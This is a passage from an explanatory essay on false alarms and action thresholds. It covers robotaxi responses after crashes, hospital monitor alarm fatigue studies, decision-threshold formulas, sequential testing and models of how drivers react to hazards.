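Sensors under the car would help, because the bodywork hides the places where a trapped person is likely to be. Judging by both cases, cars could also make better use of the evidence they already collect. Koopman points out that recognising the legs in the side camera's image would have been enough to prevent the dragging. The car should also treat a wheel that climbs over something, or slips on a dry road, as evidence of an obstruction before it diagnoses a sensor fault. In Scottsdale, the car had detected the open door, which was a strong reason to suspect that someone was beside the rear wheel. Screams picked up by a microphone would have been another strong reason.

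The software also needs to account for uncertainty about what kind of crash has happened. Cruise's system classified the crash only as a side collision and responded on that basis. If it had instead estimated a 90% chance of a side collision and a 10% chance that someone was underneath, pulling over at once would have carried a 10% risk of dragging a person.

Waiting also carries a risk. With the invented figures used earlier for a stopped car (20 passing vehicles a minute, one driver in 1,000 crashing), a 30-second pause carries about a 1% chance of a second collision. Pausing is therefore better unless a second collision would do ten times as much harm as dragging someone, which is very unlikely on a city street at 25 mph. The case for moving is stronger on a motorway, where a second collision would be more severe and a pedestrian is less likely to be present.

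Koopman's stricter standard is that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath the car, should be "unambiguous" before the car moves. This would have prevented the dragging, and it is a good standard for a city street when the car may have hit a person. Applied to every collision, it could leave a car standing in a fast lane because it had run over a piece of tyre and could not rule out something worse. Even in a city, a Cruise car that hit a traffic cone would have to wait, because Cruise's software put every struck object that was not a vehicle in the same category as a pedestrian.

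Those waits are tolerable only if somebody can end them quickly. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 stopped in its lane almost immediately. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. This is roughly the right order, although the agent's decision was easy because the child had got up and walked to the pavement. Federal investigators have not finished with the case. NHTSA said it would examine the car's "post-impact response", among other subjects, in an announcement quoted in McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026).

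Waymo has not committed to that order in every crash. According to *What to do after a collision*, Waymo's help page for riders, support staff review each collision that a car detects. The car may also drive on to find a safe place to stop, depending on the severity of the crash "and other factors". That flexibility is useful after a scraped bumper, but Cruise's robotaxi also based its response partly on estimated severity, and its estimate was wrong.

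Cruise's experience shows that a remote operator doesn't fully solve the problem either. Its operators connected within five seconds, so a pause of ten or twenty seconds might have prevented the dragging. One of them later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Yet Cruise's incident team first graded the crash as minor, based on the remote centre's report. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for the company called the emergency services, and a bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. Koopman would have kept a safety driver in the car, who could have stopped it and looked underneath. That would probably have worked, but the taxi would no longer have been driverless.

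Requests can also pile up, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Crashes that may involve a person should go to the front of the queue, ahead of questions about dark traffic lights, because someone could be under the car.

The operator must also be able to act on the answer. Telling a car to drive to the kerb is enough when a child has walked away, but freeing a trapped foot may require the car to roll back a hand's width and stop, ideally while someone beside it watches the wheel. If remote staff can't command a movement that small, first responders would need manual controls like those Smith proposes.

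## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Many of the remedies for a bad stop after a crash depend on a person answering a request quickly. Hospitals have depended on quick human responses for decades. A bedside monitor measures a patient's heart rhythm, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a value looks dangerous. The monitor cannot treat the patient, so the alarm protects them only if a nurse or doctor responds.

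Alarm fatigue is a slower or absent response to alarms among people exposed to many alarms that need no action. Researchers use the term in several ways, and *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature partly to propose a common definition. Some definitions, such as the one in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, also attribute the response to staff having become desensitised. Measuring a slow response is fairly easy, but showing that desensitisation caused it is much harder.

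### False alarms and alarms that need no action

An alarm is false if the event it reports did not happen. *Improving Clinical Alarm Management* (2017), from the US medical instrumentation association AAMI, gives the example of an electrode whose poor skin contact corrupts the signal. A non-actionable alarm may be accurate. For example, a heart rate of 135 will trigger an alarm set at 130, but a patient whose heart has beaten that fast for days may need no new care.

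Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed patients at a children's hospital and judged each alarm on both counts. Two of the most common types of alarm had very different results.

| Alarm | Number | Accurate | Needed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood oxygen, general ward | 590 | 24% | 2% |
| Heart rate, general ward | 266 | 87% | 0% |
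| Blood oxygen, intensive care | 197 | 83% | 39% |
| Heart rate, intensive care | 194 | 95% | 1% |

Better sensors could remove most of the oxygen alarms on the ward but few of the heart-rate alarms, which were mostly accurate but almost never useful. Reducing the heart-rate alarms would take wider alarm limits. Most alarms of both kinds were false activations, because the patient was not in danger. Bonafide and colleagues count both inaccurate alarms and accurate alarms that needed no response as non-actionable, so their totals combine the two.

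### How many alarms, and how many are false

The most detailed count comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored all 2,558,760 monitor alarms from five adult intensive care units, with 77 beds and 461 patients, during March 2013. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

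Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms for six types of heart rhythm against the stored heart traces and, where needed, against blood pressure, blood oxygen and medical records.

| Alarm | What it reports | Number | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | The heart quivers without pumping | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | A run of fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
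| Pause | Three seconds without a beat | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Beats from the lower chambers at a normal or slightly slow rate | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Very slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |
| All six | | 12,671 | 89% |

The 89% figure covers 12,671 alarms, only about 3% of those that made a sound, so it does not measure the false share of the rest. One patient produced 5,725 of the 12,671, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of those from other patients were false too.

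A nurse who ignored every ventricular tachycardia alarm that month would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed 12 life-threatening episodes. Of the 3,861 alarms, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of these, and that patient's implanted device ended each episode by itself. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. These were the 12 life-threatening episodes, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

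Newer counts suggest that alarms are still very frequent. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. About 340,000 of them were technical alarms, for problems such as a loose sensor. The two larger departments averaged one alarm every 30 seconds. The researchers could not tell from the data how many of the clinical alarms were false.

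*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, published in August 2026, cites about 820 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, and up to 1,503. Such totals are hard to compare because they depend on what is counted. The UCSF figure is 187 per patient per day for audible alarms alone, and about 1,250 with silent messages included.

### Why monitors over-alert

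Emergencies are rare, so even a good detector will produce mostly needless alarms. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, manufacturers add to these by choosing settings with low specificity, accepting many needless alarms in order to miss few real events.

Liability probably encourages this. The family has an obvious defendant if a monitor stays silent during a cardiac arrest, but if a nurse comes late after hundreds of needless alarms, it is hard to blame any single alarm or the company that chose the setting. Even without lawsuits, a maker would have reason to be cautious, because it does not know which patients the monitor will be used on.

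Precautions against missing a cardiac arrest can also cause false alarms. A monitor counts heartbeats by detecting the tall spike each one makes in the electrical trace. When the lower chambers of the heart stop, smaller waves from the upper chambers may continue, and software that counted them as beats would miss the arrest. The US standard therefore calls for monitors to ignore spikes below 0.15 millivolts. Drew and colleagues report that makers choose higher cut-offs, such as 0.5 millivolts, and may require the spike to appear in more than one lead (one of the electrical views of the heart). A patient with naturally small spikes then appears to have no heartbeat, and the monitor sounds a false alarm for asystole (the absence of a heartbeat). In 91% of the false asystole alarms that Drew and colleagues checked for this, a heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven leads. The monitor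 had already recorded the evidence its software needed, as the Cruise robotaxi had when its side camera captured the pedestrian's legs.

Hospitals' own settings can add to the number of alarms. UCSF had changed the alert for accelerated ventricular rhythm from the factory setting, a silent message, to an audible warning. The change produced 4,361 audible alarms in a month for a rhythm that should not be treated, according to guidelines, and none coincided with a call to the resuscitation team. UCSF had also lowered the upper heart-rate limit from 150 to 130 beats per minute. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, but nobody adjusted the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour, including silent ones, for six days.

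A nurse who notices such a problem may not be allowed to fix it. At the children's hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, changing a patient's alarm limits required a doctor's order. Nurses may also forget to adjust the settings. At UCSF, the monitor's pacemaker setting was on for only a third of patients with pacemakers, although leaving it off causes false alarms.

Extra equipment adds alarms. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014) reports 227 alarms from monitors and 199 from other devices, such as infusion pumps and ventilators, during 40 hours of observation in a Brazilian coronary unit. If each patient has five devices, and each device sounds one needless alarm every two hours, a nurse with two patients hears five needless alarms an hour. Five devices don't detect five times as many emergencies as one, however, because a single cardiac arrest may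 set off several of them.

### Deaths linked to alarms

In April 2013 The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued a warning titled *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals*. Hospitals had reported 98 alarm-related events to the commission between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of these were deaths. A US Food and Drug Administration database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010.

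One of the cases involved a 60-year-old man in intensive care in 2010 with a head injury from a falling branch. His heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell, and both set off alarms. Staff did not respond until about an hour later, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage.

These figures don't show how many people alarm fatigue kills. Reporting to The Joint Commission was mostly voluntary, and the commission warned against drawing conclusions about frequency. It called alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gave no number for it. The factors it counted include alarms that someone had wrongly switched off (36 events), alarm systems that were absent or inadequate (30) and alarms that staff could not hear everywhere (25). Alarm fatigue may well have led staff to switch off some of the alarms, but it doesn't explain why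 they couldn't hear others.

### Does exposure slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues tested this because there was little evidence from hospitals. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. When an alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms for the same child in the previous two hours.

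| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in the last two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min |
| General ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| General ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
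| General ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long in the busiest category as in the quietest. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. A statistical model smoothed these differences into a steady rise in response time on both units. The busiest categories are small, though, and their data may come from only a few children.

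An observational study like this can show that slow responses and heavy exposure go together, but not that one causes the other, because the researchers did not decide which nurses faced many alarms. A very sick patient next door, for instance, could keep a nurse busy while alarms piled up. The sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. Counting alarms from the same child is also a problem, because a nurse who has checked a wriggling toddler ten times has learned something about that toddler's sensor and may still respond quickly to other patients' alarms.

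The same team then filmed 38 nurses and 100 children, and this time adjusted for other factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and that exposure to non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. This larger study is the better guide, and it undermines the simplest version of alarm fatigue, in which two hours of frequent non-actionable alarms make a nurse slower to respond. It doesn't rule out an effect that builds up over years. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for the others. The more experienced nurses may have become numb to alarms, or better at recognising which ones matter.

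*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) covered the literature up to April 2015 and found only one other study that related alarm exposure to response time. In that study, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took 58 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to reach those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference. If response time depends on the total number of alarms but not on the share that are false, workload is a likely explanation for the delay.

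In the Swedish emergency departments, staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm the most severe alarms and 132 seconds to confirm milder ones. Confirming a severe alarm took one second longer for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while confirming a milder one took one second longer for about every five. Technical alarms alone rose from about 100 an hour before dawn to 350 in the afternoon. At the estimated rates, 250 more alarms an hour would add about two seconds for a severe alarm and 52 for a milder one. Staff seem to have prioritized the most severe alarms, although these times measure how quickly they pressed a button, not how quickly they treated the patient.

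### Inattention or a reasonable judgement?

A nurse who doesn't respond to a monitor alarm may have stopped noticing it, or may have noticed it and judged that it probably doesn't matter. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz examined how warnings lose credibility. In the cry-wolf effect, each false alarm makes the next warning less believable. This can be reasonable, because past false alarms are evidence that the next alarm may also be false.

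On the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, about 1% of clinical alarms needed action. If each visit takes two minutes, a nurse who answers every alarm spends about 200 minutes for each one that needs action. If the filming hours were split evenly between the study's two units, each ward patient produced nearly 14 clinical alarms an hour. A nurse who spent two minutes on every alarm from two such patients would have about five minutes an hour left for other work. Most nurses would face fewer alarms, because the researchers chose patients who had many. But answering every alarm immediately would harm other patients.

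Several findings suggest that nurses do make such judgements. In the larger filmed study, they responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. They also responded sooner if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention, in 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, observers followed nine nurses, who decided not to respond to 67% of the alarms that sounded while they were outside the room. The most common reason, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit*, was a "reassuring clinical context", such as a medical team already at the bedside.

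Staff also sometimes fail to notice alarms. Drew and colleagues recount another death in 2010, in which a patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Staff who had considered and dismissed the alarms would probably remember at least one. A Swedish doctor described a third possibility to Johansson and colleagues, in which everyone hears the alarm but assumes it is someone else's problem.

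People in laboratory experiments also depart from pure calculation when they respond to alarms. Bonafide and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton on "probability matching", in which people answer roughly the same share of alarms as are usually true. If 30% are true, they answer about 30%. Someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones should answer all of them if a 30% chance of a true alarm justifies responding, and none if it doesn't.

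On balance, the response times fit judgement better than inattention, because a nurse who had stopped noticing alarms could not reach the lethal ones nine minutes sooner. This evidence is not conclusive, since lethal alarms often sound different and staff may have stopped noticing only the ordinary tone. If nurses are judging correctly, telling them to respond faster takes time from other patients, and it would be better to give them more information about each alarm. At the children's hospital, the text message to the nurse's phone contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so a nurse with no other information could not tell a lethal alarm from an ordinary one.

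Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when no alarm sounds. Needless alarms mainly weaken compliance. Reliance becomes dangerous when a monitor misses things. On the UCSF monitors, a noisy signal first produced a silent "Artifact" message, which happened 538,277 times in the month. If the noise continued, the monitor sounded a warning and stopped detecting all abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. If a nurse dismissed that warning as one more technical alarm and then took comfort from the absence of rhythm alarms, the first mistake would be a failure of compliance and the second would be misplaced reliance.

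### What remedies do for alarms and for patients

Studies of remedies for alarm fatigue need to show that patients are at least as safe afterwards, because a hospital could cut the number of alarms just by switching them all off. Most studies are weak on this point. Only five of the eight studies of remedies that Paine and colleagues found measured safety. The table gives the main results from their review.

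| Remedy | Alarms | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen limit lowered from 90% to 85% (randomised trial) | 61% fewer | More spells of low oxygen |
| Disposable wires for heart monitors (randomised trial) | 29% fewer of some technical alarms | No harm reported |
| New alarm settings on a cardiac unit | 89% fewer audible alarms | No increase in harm reported |
| Several changes together on a children's ward | From 180 to 40 per patient per day | No missed emergencies reported |
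| Oxygen monitoring for every patient, with wide limits and delays | 4 per patient per day, with no earlier count | Fewer rescues and transfers to intensive care |

The clearest warning about wider alarm limits comes from *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1997), a trial that randomly assigned 647 recovery-room patients to an alarm at 90% or 85% blood oxygen. The lower limit cut the number of alarms from 1,007 to 395. But the share of patients whose oxygen stayed at or below 90% for more than a minute rose from 11% to 20%, and the share at or below 85% rose from 2% to 6%. That is roughly one extra patient at or below 85% for every 45 alarms avoided. These increases probably occurred because staff gave oxygen or woke the patient when the alarm sounded, so a later alarm meant later help. The share of alarms that were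 false fell only from 33% to 28%, so the lower limit did little to make the remaining alarms more believable.

Delaying an alarm removes alerts for dips that correct themselves. Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman calculated that waiting 15 seconds at the 90% limit would have removed 60% of the alarms, about as many as the lower limit did. They did not try this on patients, and Paine and colleagues note that it would delay the response to a sudden, severe fall in oxygen. The safe length of a delay depends on the alarm. At UCSF, requiring ventricular tachycardia to last 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the true alarms in the group of 168, but none of the 12 emergency alarms. Requiring 30 seconds would have removed more, but each of the 12 emergency alarms would have sounded half a minute into a cardiac arrest. Cardiologists have tested how longer delays in implanted defibrillators affect survival,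 but none of the eight studies in the review did so for hospital monitors.

Reports that other remedies caused no harm are only mildly reassuring. If a ward changes its alarm settings and then treats 500 patients without missing an emergency, the true rate of missed emergencies could still be as high as 3 in 500, by the usual 95% standard, and the ward might not notice a change of that size for years. The best result for patients came from a hospital that monitored everyone's oxygen, where rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. Because the hospital had added monitors for patients who had none before, the gain may have come from the extra monitoring, and the wide alarm limits and delays may only have made it bearable for the staff.

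Later work has not settled the matter. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, an August 2026 review, includes a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% cut non-actionable alarms by 43% without apparent harm. But *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found that new default settings and staff training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, October 2026) concluded that such measures may improve some alarm-related outcomes, but found little direct evidence on whether staff then watch patients better or whether the improvements last.

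Machine-learning filters are meant to avoid the trade-off by removing false alarms and keeping true ones. A heartbeat was visible in the UCSF traces during most of the false asystole alarms, which suggests that many false alarms could be removed. Suppose a filter had suppressed 90% of the false alarms in the six annotated types and 1% of the true ones. The share of true alarms would have risen from 11% to about 55%, which might well restore nurses' trust. The filter would also have silenced about 14 true alarms in a month. This would have done no harm if all of them were brief, harmless runs of fast beats, but patients could have died if they included some of the 12 emergencies. The filter's overall accuracy would be the same in either case. Paine and colleagues left experimental software out of their review and called for hospitals and manufacturers to test it together. These filters have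 not been proven to benefit patients, however well they perform on recordings.

The best recent trial of reducing hospital alarms studied mobilisation alarms, which sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up from a bed or chair. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to reduce or eliminate these alarms at staggered dates over ten months. Managers and clinicians had agreed beforehand that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days.

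Reducing the alarms narrowly passed this test. The best estimate was 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper limit of the plausible range was just under 2. For eliminating them, the estimate was 0.90 more falls and the upper limit was 3.68, so a meaningful increase remains possible. The wards also didn't fully follow their instructions. Those told to eliminate the alarms had stopped using them entirely in only 29 of 45 monthly records, which makes the effect of full removal harder to judge.

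Slow response times give good reason to doubt that these alarms prevent many falls. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to arrive, by which time an unsteady patient may already have fallen. Patients on the wards assigned to eliminate the alarms reported that their sleep was disturbed less, but the trial has not yet shown whether removing the alarms leads to more falls.

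## When to act at once and when to wait for more evidence

A nurse can usually check on a patient quickly before acting on an alarm. A car travelling at 40 mph that detects something 30 metres ahead can wait only about 0.4 seconds before braking if it is to stop in time. Whether it should brake at once depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm a needless stop would do, and what more its sensors could detect if it waited.

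### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If it is real, acting avoids an amount of harm *B*. If it is not, acting does an amount of harm *C*. Acting is better on average when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold, the probability of danger above which acting does less expected harm than not acting.

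Suppose braking for a real pedestrian avoids 100 units of harm. On an empty street, a needless stop might do 1 unit of harm by jolting the passengers, so the threshold for braking is 1/101, or about 1%. In dense, fast traffic, a needless stop could cause a rear-end crash, so the harm might be 20 units and the threshold rises to 20/120, or about 17%. A 5% chance that a pedestrian is there justifies braking on the empty street but not in the traffic, even if the sensor readings are identical.

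Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues derive it from the work of the physicians Pauker and Kassirer in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). They also warn against a double-counting error that engineers could easily make. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a person is in the road, half of such people would step clear in time, and hitting someone does 200 units of harm. If a person is there, braking avoids 100 units of harm on average, so its expected benefit is 20 units. An engineer who used the 10% chance of a collision for *p* but kept 100 for *B* would get only 10, because both numbers allow for the people who step clear.

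The formula does not specify whose harm to count. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harms of treatment more or less heavily than the harms of disease, and a patient who counts treatment harms double has double the threshold. A robotaxi company makes that choice for the driver behind, who has no say in it. Hiratsuka and colleagues used a simulator that did not count being hit from behind as the braking car's fault. A company that tuned its cars to such a score would in effect be setting *C* too low.

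### The smoke-detector principle

The best-known argument for tolerating false alarms comes from evolutionary medicine. Nesse (2018) uses it in *The smoke detector principle* to explain why panic, pain and coughing so often occur when they aren't needed. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing uses 100 calories and being attacked does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

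Nesse's threshold, the calories spent on responding divided by the calories lost to the danger, equals *C*/(*B* + *C*) because the animal spends 100 calories on fleeing even if there is a lion, so *B* is 9,900 and *B* + *C* is 10,000. Nesse's figure of 99% false alarms is right only for noises exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the share across all responses would be lower.

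The principle applies only where the response does little harm, and Nesse's simple formula also assumes that the response fully prevents the harm it is meant to avoid. Hard braking on a motorway may meet neither condition. The harm it causes depends on the traffic behind, which changes from one second to the next, and much of that harm falls on other people, whereas the animal uses its own calories. If braking came too late to prevent more than half the harm it was meant to avoid, *B* would fall to 50 and the threshold in dense traffic would rise from 17% to 29%.

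The formula also treats each alarm separately. A driver who switches off emergency braking after several false activations loses its protection against the next real danger, and *C* should include that loss too. The fact that collisions are worse than jolts is therefore not enough to justify phantom braking under the principle.

Nesse points out that blocking a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia, even though most coughs are unnecessary. This is a reason to be careful about suppressing a protective response. Better information is safer than suppression because it can reduce false alarms without causing more dangers to be missed, but gathering it takes time, during which a car keeps moving.

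### What a second of delay costs

At 40 mph a car covers 17.9 metres in a second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 22.8 metres to stop. With 30 metres of room, it stops in time if it brakes immediately. If it waits a second, it has only 12.1 metres left, and hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{17.9^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 12.1} \approx 12 \text{ metres per second},$$

or about 27 mph.

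| Delay before braking | Room left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | Stops 7 m short |
| 0.4 s | 23 m | Stops just short |
| 0.5 s | 21 m | Impact at 11 mph |
| 0.75 s | 17 m | Impact at 21 mph |
| 1 s | 12 m | Impact at 27 mph |
| 1.5 s | 3 m | Impact at 37 mph |

The car can delay braking by up to 0.4 seconds and still avoid a collision, though the delay uses up its safety margin. A camera taking 30 frames a second records 12 frames in that time. Beyond 0.4 seconds, the impact speed rises steeply. The allowable delay is also sensitive to speed and shrinks to about a twentieth of a second at 45 mph.

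Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) accounts for the drawbacks of testing by setting two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them.

A car's cameras run all the time, so looking is free and only the delay costs anything. Suppose a check is always right but takes long enough to forfeit a fraction *L* of the benefit of braking. Checking first is then better than braking at once if

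$$p < \frac{C}{C + LB}.$$

An impact at 27 mph has a little under half the energy of one at 40 mph, so *L* is roughly 0.5 for a one-second delay. In dense traffic, the car should check first if the estimated chance of a real hazard is below 20/70, or 29%, and brake at once above that. At 20%, braking is better than ignoring the object, but checking is better still. On the empty street the limit is only 1/51, or 2%, because a needless stop does so little harm that checking gains almost nothing. Real checks are sometimes wrong, which lowers both limits.

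### Three frames of the same shadow

Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for wartime quality control, offers a general way to decide how long a car should keep checking a possible hazard. After each observation, the inspector updates the odds that there is a problem and stops as soon as they are high enough to act on or low enough to dismiss. Clear cases end quickly, so the method needs fewer observations on average than a test that has the same error rates but fixes the number of observations in advance.

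Each observation multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a real obstacle appears in every camera frame, while a harmless scene produces a false report in 10% of frames. Each report then multiplies the odds by 10. If the odds start at 1 to 800, one report raises the probability to about 1.2%, enough to justify braking on the empty street. Reaching the 17% threshold in dense traffic takes three reports, or a tenth of a second.

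This works only if the errors in different frames are unrelated. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Suppose that a shadow causes a false report in every frame of 1% of harmless scenes, and that random errors cause false reports in 9% of the frames in the other scenes. The overall rate of false reports is still about 10%.

| Frames reporting an obstacle | Probability if errors are unrelated | Probability if some come from a lasting shadow |
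|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 10% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never above about 11% |

In the right-hand column, no number of frames would justify braking in dense traffic. Extra frames rule out random errors, but not persistent ones, such as mistaking a shadow for a lorry. Waiting for ten agreeing frames would delay braking by a third of a second, and the last seven would add very little information.

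Waiting is worthwhile if it brings a different kind of evidence. A radar reading could settle whether the camera is seeing a shadow or an object, unless a bridge is causing both the shadow and a misleading echo. The car's movement may also help, because a flat shadow and an upright object change shape differently in the image as the car approaches.

### Four ways to combine acting and checking

A reflex is a response that engineers have worked out in advance and the machine carries out when triggered, without further evaluation. Belief revision means changing the estimate of the situation as new evidence arrives, before or during an action. Most real systems use both.

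The table compares four designs in the same situation. The car is travelling at 40 mph with 30 metres of room, and the check takes one second and is always right. The driver behind starts at the same speed, reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes as hard as the car does.

| Design | If the obstacle is real | If the check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Act, then check: brake fully at once | Stops 7 m short | Car loses 16 mph, driver behind loses 10.5 m of gap |
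| Check, then act: keep going until the answer arrives | Impact at 27 mph | No loss |
| Graded action: brake at 3 m/s² during the check, then fully | Impact at 12 mph | Car loses 7 mph, driver behind loses 4.5 m |
| Independent fast layer: a slower planner checks, and a separate system brakes fully at the last moment that avoids a collision | Stops just short | Car loses 9 mph, driver behind loses 6.3 m |

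A driver following half a second behind at 40 mph is 9 metres back. If the car in front braked fully at once, that whole gap would be used up, while the other designs would leave some room.

Checking first looks bad here because the obstacle is so close. If the car had detected it at 60 metres, it could have checked for two seconds and still stopped in time. Longer-range sensors therefore reduce needless braking as well as collisions, if engineers design the car to use the extra time for checking.

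The fast layer appears to do best, but its result depends on knowing the distance and the road surface exactly. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs 32 metres to stop, so the last safe moment to brake has already passed. A practical version has to act earlier, which brings back some of the false activations. It also needs its own evidence, because if both layers use the same camera, the same shadow can mislead them both.

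Graded action, such as slowing a little, leaves a car able to stop, steer or speed up again. But the car has to respond more strongly if the danger doesn't go away. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed for 3,791 vehicles, describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. Slowing was a reasonable way to gain time to assess the water, but a car that enters it could lose control and no longer be able to stop or steer. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding.

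### How human drivers change their minds

Drivers' reactions are hard to time in real traffic because a hazard often has no clear beginning. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarises a solution that Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022, which treats a driver's response as belief updating. They measure reaction time from the moment events first conflict with what the driver expected. In their model, the driver responds once enough surprising evidence has built up.

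Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, turned this idea into a simulation. Active inference is a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts to keep its surprise low. The simulated driver predicts a range of paths for the other vehicle and adds up its surprise as events unfold. It keeps to its current plan until the total reaches a threshold, then makes a new one. In one run, a car ahead braked suddenly. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough evidence and 0.2 to switch pedals.

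The researchers, most of whom work at Waymo, adjusted the model by hand to fit two kinds of conflict. They then tested it, without further changes, on a third, in which a car turned right on red into the driver's path. In that test, the model's median reaction times across 96 simulated runs of each variant were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of 26 people in a driving simulator. When an oncoming car drifted straight towards them at a medium angle, most people crashed, and the model also crashed in 82% of runs. The fit was weaker in other cases. For instance, when the oncoming car came only partly into the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

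When the simulated driver did not wait for evidence to build up, it replanned at every step and reacted as soon as it detected a change. This avoided every collision with a car that turned right without stopping first, but caused collisions in most runs where the oncoming car came only partly into the lane. In those runs, the simulated driver braked early because it could not yet tell which side was safe, and came to a complete stop. By the time the other car's path was clear, the stopped driver could no longer steer out of the way.

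The model normally assumes that other drivers will obey the rules, which delays its response to those who don't. Without that assumption, it resolved nearly every conflict at the junction but became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because it planned for every movement that other vehicles could physically make. In terms of the action threshold, its initial estimate of the probability of danger was too high.

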